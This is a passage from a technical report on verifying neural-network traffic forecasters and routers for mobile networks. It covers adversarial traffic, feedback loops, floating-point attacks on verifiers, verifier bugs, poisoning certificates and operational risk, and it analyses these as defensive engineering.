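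An exact answer takes a lot of computing time. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, combined a neural network with the equations of a power grid and call the exact problem intractable. They solved a looser version and added constraints step by step until the bound was tight enough. On grids of 14 to 200 nodes, this often gave a far tighter guarantee than a leading commercial solver reached on the exact problem. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, also penalised worst-case violations of the grid's limits during training. In experiments on systems of 57 to 793 nodes, they report verifying all operational constraints on large grids, which they say nobody had done before. Certified training can therefore target the allocation as well as the prediction, at least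 where fixed physical equations describe what happens after the prediction.

### Learned routing without a separate forecast

An operator can train one neural network to output the allocation directly, instead of using a separate forecaster and allocator. Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) did this for wide-area networks between datacentres in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*. Their system, DOTE, takes the 12 most recent tables of traffic between every pair of sites and outputs how to split each pair's traffic among several paths for the next few minutes. Its usual objective is to minimise the load on the busiest link, as a share of that link's capacity.

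An example in the paper shows why even the best forecast can produce a bad allocation. Sites A and B both send traffic to D, either directly or through C, and every link has a capacity of 1. In each interval, one of the two sites, chosen at random, has a demand of 5/3 and the other has 5/6. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the average, 5/4 for each site. The best routing for that forecast sends two thirds of each site's traffic directly, so the busier site's direct link has to carry 10/9, which is 11% over its capacity. Even a valid certificate that the forecast cannot change would not prevent this overload. Sending 60% of the traffic directly would keep every link within capacity.

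During training, a program multiplies the splits that DOTE's neural network proposes by the demand that actually arrived, adds up the load on each link and adjusts the neural network to lower the highest load. For verification, an operator could append the same load calculation to the neural network, as in ml4acopf. The neural network has only five fully connected layers of 128 units, but its input is large. For GEANT, a European research network with 23 sites, the input is 12 tables of demand between 506 pairs of sites, or about 6,000 readings, roughly twice as many as DeepCog has.

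A second version of DOTE maximises the total traffic carried and sets a cap on each path. A final step scales the caps down so that they never exceed a link's capacity. Perry and colleagues prove that, after this step, the cap on any path changes by at most 2·C_max/C_min times the total change in the neural network's raw outputs, where C_max and C_min are the largest and smallest link capacities. If links range from 10 to 100 Gbit/s, the factor is 20. They needed the bound to show that training converges. An operator would also need it to carry a certificate through this last step, but it does not limit how far an attacker can move the raw outputs.

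Perry and colleagues compared DOTE with an oracle that knows the coming demand. To test DOTE's robustness, they multiplied each demand in the test data by its own random factor. The table gives the average gap between DOTE and the oracle in the load on the busiest link.

| Network and traffic | Factors within 10% | Within 25% | Within 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEANT, recorded | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
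| Cogentco, synthetic | 0.54% | 0.57% | 0.60% |
| GtsCe, synthetic | 0.51% | 0.56% | 0.61% |

With the largest factors on GEANT, the gap was at most 28% in 99 of 100 cases. The results on synthetic traffic are weaker evidence because, as Perry and colleagues note, the model that generated it lacks the complex patterns of real demand.

Perry and colleagues also ran DOTE for four weeks without retraining, on GEANT and on Abilene, an American research network. The weekly average gap in the load on the busiest link never exceeded 3.1%. For the version that maximises total traffic, the gap on Abilene grew from 1.6% in the first week to 6.2% in the fourth with one choice of paths, and from 1.1% to 5.5% with another. On GEANT, the gap for this version started at about 5% or 6% and barely changed. They conclude that retraining once a month could be enough.

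### Why random noise missed the worst cases

These tests measure how well DOTE performs on traffic that resembles the recordings. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (2024), Namyar, Schapira and colleagues searched for traffic that would make DOTE fail, and found cases in which it performed six times worse than the optimum. Michael Schapira is also one of DOTE's designers.

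Namyar and colleagues' gray-box search is a compromise between two older approaches. A white-box tool such as MetaOpt needs an exact mathematical model of every component, which is laborious to write for a large neural network and the system around it. A black-box tool only runs the system, changes the input slightly and keeps the change if the result gets worse, which is slow when there are thousands of inputs. The gray-box tool uses knowledge of some components but doesn't need a precise model of all of them. DOTE suits this search because every step from its input to the load on the busiest link is differentiable, so a program can calculate whether to raise or lower each demand to increase that load, much as projected gradient descent does for a forecaster.

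A hypothetical example shows how much a test with random noise can miss. Two links have equal capacity, and each carries 100 equal demands. Any demand could use either link, but the router must assign them before they arrive, and it has learned to split them evenly. If each demand changes independently by a random amount of up to 35%, most of the changes cancel out. The load on each link typically varies by about 2%, and the busier link carries only about 1% more than it would with perfect foresight. An adversary with the same limit can raise every demand on one link by 35% and lower every demand on the other by 35%. The first link then carries 35% more than its normal load, whereas a router with perfect foresight would have moved traffic to the other link and kept both at their normal load. Random noise could also produce this pattern, but the chance that all 200 demands would change in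 the required direction, regardless of size, is 1 in 2^200.

The factor of six also depends on which demands the search could use, and the abstract that reports it does not state a limit. If the search could choose any traffic the sites can physically send, it may have found a worst case that no real set of customers would produce. If it had to stay close to recorded demands, the result would be much more alarming. The operator should therefore not read six as the expected loss under attack. Like any attack result, it is only a lower bound on the worst case within the set that Namyar and colleagues searched.

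Other researchers found a milder version of the weakness in ordinary traffic. *FIGRET* (2024), which proposes a rival routing system, reports that DOTE performed best on average among the existing methods it tested. On GEANT, DOTE stayed close to the oracle most of the time but had occasional peaks. On rapidly changing traffic between server racks in a datacentre, it did worse than the rival on average and in bad cases. *FIGRET* attributes the weakness to unexpected bursts, which also occur in real wide-area traffic.

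### An allocator that responds smoothly

*Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy et al., 2025) keeps the conventional allocator but changes its objective so that similar forecasts lead to similar allocations. The paper examines cloud networks that operators divide into regions, each with its own controller, so that one faulty controller cannot bring down the whole network. Every controller measures traffic separately and computes routes for the entire network. Even without an attacker, the controllers' demand estimates for the same period in a large commercial network differed by more than 10% for a quarter of site pairs. Some of the resulting allocations differed by almost 80%, and the conflict between them could load links 30% beyond capacity.

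The usual allocator solves a linear program, which may have many equally good solutions. Suppose a demand of 9 Gbit/s can take a northern or a southern route, each with a capacity of 10, and the program minimises the sum of the two routes' loads. Every split is equally good, so a solver may send everything north. If another controller estimates the demand at 9.5, its solver may send everything south. Devraj and colleagues' system, SYMPHONY, adds a penalty

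λ · (u_1² + u_2² + …),

where u_e is the load on link e as a share of its capacity and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because squares grow faster for busier links, the best solution is now an even split. The estimates of 9 and 9.5 put 4.50 and 4.75 Gbit/s on each route.

Devraj and colleagues prove that, if the new objective is strictly convex (so that it has a single best solution), the allocation changes by at most a constant L times the change in demand. This is the condition for carrying a forecast bound over to the allocation, but they do not calculate L, which an operator would need for a guarantee in Gbit/s. The penalty alone can't make the objective strictly convex in the path flows when a network has more paths than links. GEANT has 37 links and about 2,000 paths, four for each of its 506 pairs. The paper describes extra terms that would restore strict convexity, but the tested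 version omits them, so the proved bound does not apply to its individual paths. The total load on each link, which matters most for congestion, still has a single best value.

The remedy also works only if the allocator can split traffic in any proportion. A quadratic penalty would not remove the jump in the block example, because a slice still cannot have two and an eighth blocks.

In the experiments, SYMPHONY's worst-case excess of traffic over capacity was one-fourteenth that of an existing decentralised system. Devraj and colleagues compared it with DOTE on a large private network. They trained a separate copy of DOTE for each region on altered versions of 300 consecutive traffic tables, then tested on 100 later ones. SYMPHONY carried more traffic without congestion even on randomly chosen tables. When the goal was to limit the load on the busiest link, the two performed about equally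 on random tables, but DOTE did worse on the 100 tables that differed most from its training data.

This comparison supports the gray-box finding that DOTE is weakest far from its training data. However, it puts DOTE at a disadvantage by training it on less data than Perry and colleagues did. They used three quarters of their recordings, or roughly 29,000 tables for Abilene. The worst case here is also much less severe than one from a targeted search, because it uses the most unusual recorded traffic, which was not optimized to cause harm.

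### When a reservation shapes the next measurement

The analyses so far treat each allocation separately. In operation, an allocation can affect the reading that follows it. In the block example, the factory slice had a demand of 6 Gbit/s and received capacity for 4. A probe that counts transmitted bytes then reports 4, and the small forecaster lowers the factory's next forecast from 8 to 6, although its customers' demand has not changed. Write d for the demand and c for the reserved capacity. The reading, before anyone alters it, is

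min(d, c).

The path caps in DOTE have the same effect, since a path carries the smaller of its cap and its share of the demand. Perry and colleagues assume that the provider can estimate the true demand after each interval, and they tested DOTE on recorded demands, which its decisions could not influence.

Feedback makes the error from a single false reading last longer. Loads are again fractions of a 10 Gbit/s peak, and demand on the small forecaster's slice stays at 0.6. One reading is wrongly 0.2, so the forecaster reserves 0.40 and the slice is 0.20 short. If the next reading is the true demand, the next reservation is 0.60 and covers it, but if the reading is only the 0.40 that the network carried, the next reservation is 0.50 and customers are short again. The forecaster then recovers, because its margin of 0.2 lets the measured traffic rise.

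The margin may not cover the effect of a sustained attack. Suppose the attacker lowers every new reading by 0.25. The forecaster's certificate for ε = 0.25 guarantees a reservation of at least 0.55 when the true load stays at 0.6, so an operator might expect shortages of at most 0.05. The successive reservations are shown below.

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
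| Probe measures demand | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probe measures carried traffic | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

By the eighth interval, the slice has a third of the capacity it needs. The certificate is correct at every step, but its "true reading" is the traffic the network carried, which shrinks along with the reservation. If the attacker lowers the readings by only 0.20, the reservation stays at 0.60 and no shortage occurs. The collapse therefore begins as soon as the attacker lowers the readings by more than the margin, and a test with ε = 0.20 would not detect it.

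Feedback can also inflate reservations. Video applications often choose a higher bit rate when they have more capacity, so a slice that receives too much capacity may carry more traffic, which then raises the demand forecast.

### What a guarantee over several steps requires

To rule out such a spiral, the operator has to describe the whole loop, including parts that a certificate for one forecast leaves out. The description must cover the range of possible demand and how fast it can change, the false readings an attacker can add in each interval, the allocator and every slice that competes for capacity, and what the probes measure when capacity runs short.

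With this description, the operator can join several copies of the forecaster and allocator end to end. The reservation from each copy limits the reading that enters the next, and the verifier treats the chain as one large network. Covering an hour in five-minute intervals takes 12 copies. Version 2.0 of the specification language can express a property that applies the same network several times, but the bounds loosen with every copy, as they do with every layer, and the result covers only that hour.

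A proof by induction has no such time limit. The operator looks for a set of normal situations and proves that no situation in the set causes a shortage and that each one leads to another in the set. The small forecaster is simple enough for the operator to do this by hand. Suppose demand changes by at most r between intervals, and every reading is within ε of the true demand.

1. If current demand is d, the newest reading is at least d − ε and the previous one is at least d − r − ε.
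2. The small forecaster reserves 0.2 plus either the newest reading or the average of the two readings, whichever is lower. The reservation is therefore at least 0.2 + d − ε − r/2.
3. The next demand is at most d + r, so the reservation covers it whenever ε + 1.5r ≤ 0.2.
4. Without a shortage, the network carries the whole demand. The next reading is therefore within ε of the true demand again, and the argument repeats.

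With ε = 0.1, the forecaster never causes a shortage as long as demand changes by no more than about 0.067 of the peak, or 0.67 Gbit/s, per interval. The proof assumes that the allocator grants the full reservation. The allocator did not do so at the shared site in the opening example, so the operator would need one proof that covers both slices.

For a real forecaster, a verifier would have to establish steps 2 and 3 for every window that the demand limits allow, from a quiet night to the evening peak. This input set is far larger than a small box around one recorded window. The operator could divide the day into cases and prove each separately, provided the proofs also cover the transitions between them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios to break up a similar problem for autonomous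 systems, where the size of the perception networks makes formal verification difficult.

The limit r is the weakest part of the induction, because customers can exceed it. If a concert ends and demand jumps by more than r, the slice may run short, and the next reading may then be too low by more than ε. Even without an attack, the proof does not apply from that interval until demand and readings are back within their limits.

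## Differences between the verified model and the running system

A verifier proves a property of a model with fixed weights, usually assuming exact arithmetic. The program the operator runs also preprocesses the raw measurements, rounds the result of each calculation, and gets new weights at each retraining. A property proved for the model may therefore not hold for the program.

### Preprocessing

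Traffic counters report bytes, and a preprocessing step usually rescales the readings so that the highest on record becomes 1. If verification starts after this step, the limit ε applies to the scaled readings, which an attacker may be able to change by distorting the scale.

Suppose the program divides each reading by the highest load of the past 30 days, currently 10 Gbit/s. At a steady load of 6 Gbit/s, the inputs x1 and x2 to the small forecaster from the earlier sections, y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), are both 0.6. An attacker's phones then add 1 Gbit/s at the busiest moment of one day, which raises the maximum to 11 Gbit/s. For the next 30 days, a steady load of 6 Gbit/s produces inputs of 0.545 instead, even though the phones have stopped. A later step converts the forecast back into Gbit/s, and the damage depends on which maximum that step uses.

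| Event | Maximum | Scaled readings | Forecast | Reservation, new maximum | Reservation, old maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 8.0 Gbit/s | 8.0 Gbit/s |
| Phones add 1 Gbit/s at the peak | 11 | 0.545 | 0.745 | 8.2 Gbit/s | 7.5 Gbit/s |
| A faulty counter reports 20 Gbit/s | 20 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 10.0 Gbit/s | 5.0 Gbit/s |

If both steps use the new maximum, the errors mostly cancel because this forecaster follows a steady load one for one, and only its margin grows with the scale. If the second step still uses 10, the faulty counter leaves the slice 1 Gbit/s short of its current load.

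The minimum is just as vulnerable to false readings. If a cell's load ranges from 2 to 12 Gbit/s and the program scales this range to 0–1, a load of 8 Gbit/s becomes 0.6. If one false reading of zero lowers the minimum to 0, the same load becomes 0.67.

In each case a single false reading changed every input in the window, so a certificate that covers changes only to the newest reading does not apply. If all 470 of DeepCog's base stations shared one maximum, a false reading at one station would change all 2,820 inputs, so a certificate that covers changes at only a limited number of stations would not apply either.

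The simplest remedy is to fix the scaling constants at training and store them with the weights. Dividing a change in Gbit/s by a constant then converts it to scaled units. However, as traffic grows, the model eventually receives inputs above 1, which it never saw in training, and this continues until the next retraining sets new constants.

Gap filling can also repeat a false reading, because a common rule reuses the last value when a report is missing. If an attacker raises one reading from 0.6 to 0.7 and then blocks the next report, the small forecaster receives 0.7 twice and reserves 0.90. Changing only the newest reading could have raised the reservation to no more than 0.85.

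Aggregation can shrink an error or preserve it in full. If a five-minute reading averages ten samples whose true value is 0.6, and one is falsely recorded as 1.0, the average is 0.64. A program that records the highest sample instead reports 1.0.

An operator can include these steps in the verified function. Averaging and scaling by constants are linear, a maximum takes a few ReLU units, and the gap-filling rule depends only on which reports are missing. Six readings allow 64 patterns of missing reports, so proving a property in advance takes up to 64 proofs instead of one. A certificate for a single forecast needs only one proof because the pattern is already known.

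### Rounding errors

Computers usually run neural networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At this precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2^24) gives 16,777,216. Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. If the machine subtracts first, the result is 1 in single precision too.

Rounding errors can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that they had made more robust through adversarial training. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that its label was stable. Then they took the permitted image closest to a different label and changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002. They tried this with 64 images on five implementations of the same networks, and in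 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

This attack usually does less harm to a forecaster than to a classifier. A tiny error can flip a classifier's label if the output crosses a boundary, while an error of one millionth in a forecast amounts to only 10 kbit/s on a 10 Gbit/s scale. But if an allocator rounds forecasts to whole blocks, a tiny error can decide whether a slice gets another 4 Gbit/s. An operator could ask the verifier to prove a floor of 0.701 where 0.70 is enough, which adds a margin of 10 Mbit/s. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin guarantees nothing by itself, because the verifier's own errors may be larger and someone can design the network to magnify its rounding errors.

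Later researchers designed networks for this purpose. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built one that causes numerical errors inside the verifier's optimisation program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited differences between the proof and the machine that runs the network. In a digit classifier, they hid neurons that compute sums like the one above, and used the result to switch on false labels. On the same graphics processor and software, one of these networks labelled 98.11% of digits correctly when it processed them ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

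Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them detected the easiest of the three networks that react to the order of addition, but none detected the hardest one or a network that reacts to precision. The hardest one never malfunctioned in the eight environments where they ran it, so the danger from that network is theoretical so far. These attacks require control over the weights, so they concern an operator that buys its forecaster from a supplier much more than one that trains its own.

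A verifier can avoid the problem if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier copies that order, precision and rounding exactly. The certificate then expires with any change of hardware, software library or batch size. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general, but an operator can use a looser limit. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the error of adding n products in single precision, in any order, is at most about

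n × 6 × 10^−8 × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

For a neuron with 2,820 inputs whose products add up to 10 in absolute value, the formula gives an allowance of 0.0017, though later layers may amplify the error. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 it gives about 6, so a verifier that included this allowance could not miss the hidden 1. The formula does not cover the fast convolution method in Jia and Rinard's experiment, which needs its own analysis.

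### Compressed weights

A program may compress each weight to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which causes larger errors than ordinary rounding. In a simple scheme for weights between −1 and 1, each weight is rounded to a multiple of 1/127 for 8 bits or 1/7 for 4 bits. The table shows this rounding applied to all the constants in the small forecaster.

| Storage | Margin | Share of a rise subtracted | Reservation at a steady 0.6 | Floor if both readings may be wrong by 0.1 |
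|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 8 bits | 0.197 | 0.504 | 0.797 | 0.697 |
| 4 bits | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.743 | 0.643 |

The proven bound for the exact model, that it always reserves at least 0.70, therefore fails for both compressed versions. One falls short by about 30 Mbit/s and the other by about 570 Mbit/s. Many programs keep constants such as the margin at higher precision, which would avoid most of this shortfall.

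The operator should verify the compressed weights, which is no harder than verifying the originals. Verification becomes harder if the program also rounds the results between layers, because each rounding adds a jump to the function the model computes. Jia and Rinard note that coarse rounding can also help. If all weights are multiples of one fixed step and all intermediate results are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the machine's error is less than half of that product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, so the verifier and the machine compute the same numbers. The resulting model is coarser, however, and when they wrote in 2020, researchers had done relatively little work on training and verifying such networks.

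### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a reported counterexample is real. The small forecaster reserves at least 0.70 whenever both readings are at least 0.5. If both readings are 0.49995, it reserves 0.69995. A referee who accepted inputs up to 0.0001 outside the permitted range would wrongly accept these readings as a counterexample, even though the property is true.

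Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed such a tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues note that two contradictory answers could both have counted as correct. For 2026, the organisers checked each input submitted as a counterexample against the original limits, without any tolerance, and then ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample also refuted any rival's claim of a proof. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still got full points, but the organisers did not penalise rivals that claimed a proof.

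This makes the verdicts reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another machine might still give different results in borderline cases. The rule is more useful if an operator runs each counterexample on the production system. Each check takes one run of the model.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier based on a sound method may still contain programming errors. Users can easily check a counterexample, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless somebody finds an input that refutes it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides test networks with known counterexamples that are hard to find.

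They trained each network to make mistakes by a very small margin at a few chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted input for which a strong attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, found a counterexample nearby. This left 206 problems across 26 small networks. The property is false in all 206, so any claimed proof reveals an error.

| Verifier | False proofs among the 206 problems |
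|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on how it splits the problem |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on how it splits the problem |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 (does not support the transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 (does not support the transformers) |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both use. The library handled average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their averages, as if neighbouring patches never overlapped. In some of the test networks they did overlap, and the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although Marabou's developers suspect its connection to an outside optimisation program.

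Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition adopted a version of the test in 2025, again with only false properties. In the main group of tests in 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. They may omit some false proofs, because the organisers generally learn of one only when another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

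Running a second verifier roughly doubles the computing time. It catches many errors, but only if the two programs are independent. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT, for example, would not have exposed the pooling error. Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that this works only with particular verifiers, and the competition's organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. An operator could also plant counterexamples in a copy of its forecaster and test whether the verifier wrongly certifies the copy.

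### Verifying again after each update

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so every retraining voids it. Whether the operator can re-verify the model before the next retraining depends on how many properties there are and how many are hard to prove. Suppose each of 470 cells has its own model with 1,000 if-then properties, and each proof takes one second. One machine would take 5.4 days to prove them all. That is fast enough for monthly retraining, the interval Perry and colleagues suggested for their routing network, but daily retraining would require six machines.

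Hard queries can account for most of the computing time. In the tests of certified training described earlier, 5% of the queries ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer. The same share here would add 272 days of computing, so verifying the model after each retraining would take about ten machines even if retraining were monthly, and the properties checked by those queries would remain unproved.

The operator can save time by reusing the old proof. One way is to bound how far the new forecaster can differ from the old one. Suppose retraining changes the small forecaster to

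y = 0.19 + x2 − 0.52·max(0, x2 − x1).

The new reservation is lower than the old one by 0.01 plus 0.02 times the rise in load. If both readings lie between 0.5 and 0.7, the rise is at most 0.2 and the difference at most 0.014. Since the old floor was 0.70, the new reservation must be at least 0.686, and no further search is needed to show this. The true new floor is 0.69, so an operator that needs exactly 0.69 has to run a full verification.

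Another way to save work after an update is to reuse the boxes into which the verifier divided the inputs for the old model. Interval arithmetic needed 64 boxes to prove that the old model reserves at least 0.68. Starting from these 64, the verifier skips the 63 larger boxes it had tried and divided. For the new model, only the box with the lowest readings fails the requirement, and halving it once completes the proof. After a large update, many boxes would fail and reusing them would save little.

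Until the new proof is complete, the operator can keep the old weights in service. The certificate still applies to them, but the older model may fit current traffic less well.

### Poisoned training data

Repeated verification doesn't reveal whether somebody tampered with the training data. Miermont and colleagues measured how much retraining on attacked traffic raises the cost, but an operator would need an upper limit on the damage. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, propose a method from control theory for image classifiers. They treat training as a sequence of steps, each of which changes the weights, and look for a function B of the weights that satisfies three conditions:

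1. B is zero or negative for all possible starting weights.
2. B is positive for all unsafe weights, meaning those with which test accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed amount.
3. If B is zero or negative before a training step, it is still zero or negative afterwards, however the attacker changed the data within the limit.

Such a function is called a barrier certificate. Training starts where B ≤ 0 and can never reach a point where B > 0, so the final weights are safe. The argument is by induction, like the one for successive reservations.

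Nobody can write down B for a network with millions of weights. Taheri and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to act as B, using 1,500 to 5,000 models that they trained with different amounts of poisoning. They then check the conditions on another 200 to 2,500 models. If all N of these pass, the probability that a new random case violates a condition is at most p, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

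N ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p).

With 1,800 models and 99.99% confidence, p is about 0.5%.

| Images | Share poisoned | Certified change per image | Limit seen in the samples | Certified accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 0.13 in every pixel | 0.14 | 90% | 0.5% |
| House numbers | 10% | 0.23 in every pixel | 0.25 | 80% | 0.6% |
| House numbers | 90% | 0.92 (Euclidean) | 1.21 | 75% | 1.3% |
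| Small photographs | 20% | 0.52 (Euclidean) | 0.61 | 70% | 1.5% |

The probability p in the guarantee refers to poisoning scenarios drawn at random in the same way as the samples, although Taheri and colleagues describe the guarantee as worst-case. A real attacker would instead look for the one scenario in 200 that the guarantee leaves out, or use a method missing from the samples. The certified limits are close to those seen in the samples, but this is only weak evidence that they are tight, because both come from the same kinds of attack. The published procedure also keeps only the weights from the start and end of each training run, so it does not test the third condition at the weights in between.

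Forecasting adds another difficulty because the method covers changes to the images but not to their labels. In traffic records, the label for one training example is also an input to later examples. If each example takes six readings as input, one false reading corrupts one label and the inputs of up to six later examples.

The computation also takes considerable time. Taheri and colleagues report run times of 13 to 138 minutes per experiment. One experiment with 2,600 large models took 81 minutes on four graphics processors, or about two seconds per model. That is so short that the reported times may leave out some of the training. If a small traffic forecaster took ten seconds to train, 5,800 training runs would take 16 hours per cell and 315 days for 470 cells on one machine. The operator would have to repeat these runs whenever the training data changed.

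Ensembles can give a guarantee without sampling attacks. The designer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. Classifiers combine them by voting, and forecasters could use the median. Suppose nine models learn from nine different weeks and an attacker has altered at most four of those weeks. The median then stays within the range of forecasts from the unaltered weeks. To fall below that range, the five lowest forecasts would all have to come from altered weeks, and there are at most four of those. The same reasoning applies to the five highest.

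This holds however the attacker altered the four weeks, but it doesn't limit how far apart the clean forecasts are. Each model also learns from a ninth of the data, and every forecast takes nine runs. Each model needs its own scaling constants, because a shared false maximum would distort all nine forecasts.

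## Operational risks outside the certificate, and safeguards against them

Suppose an operator had a perfect certificate, one so tight that the operator could cancel all the damage from altered readings. The Milan attack experiment allows a rough estimate of how many shortages this would prevent. Miermont and colleagues' forecasters reserved too little capacity in 2.9% of intervals without an attack and in 10.5% under attack. If somebody attacks 1% of intervals, the overall rate is

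0.99 × 2.9% + 0.01 × 10.5% = 2.98%.

Attacks add only about 0.08 percentage points to this rate. Over a year of ten-minute intervals, an average cell would have about 1,560 shortages, and the certificate would prevent about 40 of them. Attacks would have to occur in 38% of all intervals to add as many shortages as ordinary forecasting errors do.

### An attacker who chooses the moment

This estimate assumes that attacks fall on average intervals, but an attacker can wait for one in which the forecast barely exceeds demand. In Milan, the continuous attack created new shortages in at least 7.6% of intervals. An attacker who targets only 1% of intervals could in principle choose all of them from that group, and the last column below assumes this.

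| Share of intervals attacked | Overall shortage rate, average moments | Overall shortage rate, best moments for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.91% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.98% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 3.66% | about 10.5% |

At 1%, the attacks now add one percentage point, thirteen times the first estimate, and cause about a quarter of all shortages. A real attacker would probably achieve less, because they would need to know both the forecast and the coming demand, and an isolated attack would not benefit from false readings left in the window by earlier attacks.

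An attacker can also target many cells at once. If Milan's 25 cells ran short of capacity independently, ten or more would run short together in about one interval in a billion. Real cells share an evening peak, so simultaneous shortages are more common than that, but an attacker could cause one deliberately. A shared reserve that covers two or three short cells would not cover ten. A certificate is therefore more useful to an operator concerned about a single large shortage across many cells than to one that pays a small fee for each shortage.

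### Demand that nobody predicted

Honest customers can cause a shortage without any attack. The small forecaster from the earlier sections, y = 0.2 + x2 − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1), reserves 0.80 when both readings are 0.6. If a concert ends and demand reaches 0.85, the slice is 0.05 short even though every reading was correct.

After a reading of 0.85, the forecaster raises its reservation to 0.2 + 0.85 − 0.125 = 0.925, which is enough to cover that level of demand. If demand then climbs to 1.0, the slice is short again, by 0.075.

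The operator could reserve a larger margin, such as a conformal one based on past errors, but covering every surge may cost more than it saves. An extra 0.05 of the peak would have covered the demand of 0.85. With α = 5 in DeepCog's cost model, one shortage costs as much as a surplus of five times the peak, so the extra margin saves money only if it prevents a shortage in more than one interval in 100. An operator who expects such a surge once a month would save money by accepting the shortage. For emergency calls, the same operator would presumably choose a much larger α.

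### Traffic unlike the training data

Unlike a brief surge, distribution shift can change what normal traffic looks like for months. When governments closed offices and schools in the spring of 2020, many people who had used the network in city centres during the day began using it from home.

Suppose the load in a residential cell at 11 a.m. rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and stays there. A rule that reserves last week's load at the same hour plus 0.2 provides 0.6, so the cell is 0.1 short at that hour every day for a week. After two readings of 0.7, the small forecaster reserves 0.9. A model that relies on recent readings adapts within minutes, while one that has learned the old daily pattern may keep predicting it until the next retraining. A certificate for either model would remain mathematically valid throughout.

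Slower changes also do damage. In the tests described earlier, Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues' forecast intervals were less reliable after four weeks, and DOTE's routing for total traffic was worse on one network.

Even traffic from an ordinary day can be unfamiliar to a model. Lo Schiavo and colleagues examined a forecaster that divides its readings by a running level before they enter the neural network, and multiplies the output by the same level. The level follows the formula

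new level = ω × newest reading + (1 − ω) × old level,

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. At one base station, Instagram traffic stayed near zero for a long period and then peaked, after which the forecasts rose far above the real demand. The difficulty begins in training. If the level has sunk to 0.01 and the next load is 0.5, the network has to learn a target of 0.5/0.01 = 50, although steady traffic gives targets near 1. A few such targets can dominate the loss. Lo Schiavo and colleagues solved the problem by setting a minimum for the level. With a minimum of 0.1, the same target would be 5.

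A certificate for windows close to typical daytime traffic would not have exposed this fault. An if-then property, such as a limit on the forecast after a series of near-zero readings, might have exposed it, but only if someone had thought to test a quiet base station.

### Verifying agreement between models

In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to test a model on unfamiliar inputs when nobody knows the right answers. They train several neural networks on the same data, starting from different random weights, and use a verifier to find out how far apart their outputs can get. They hypothesize that good models behave alike while bad ones fail in different ways, so a model that disagrees with the rest is probably bad.

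For two networks N1 and N2 and a set Ψ of inputs, they define the disagreement as the smallest number α for which

the distance between N1(x) and N2(x) is at most α, for every x in Ψ.

(This α has nothing to do with the α in the cost model.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Join two of the networks into one that computes both outputs from the same input.
2. Ask the verifier whether any input in Ψ makes the outputs differ by at least a trial value. If so, raise the trial value, and otherwise lower it, halving the remaining range each time.
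3. Repeat this for every pair, and give each network a score equal to its average disagreement with the others.
4. Remove the networks with the highest scores (a quarter of them, in the experiments) and recalculate, until the remaining scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds is over.

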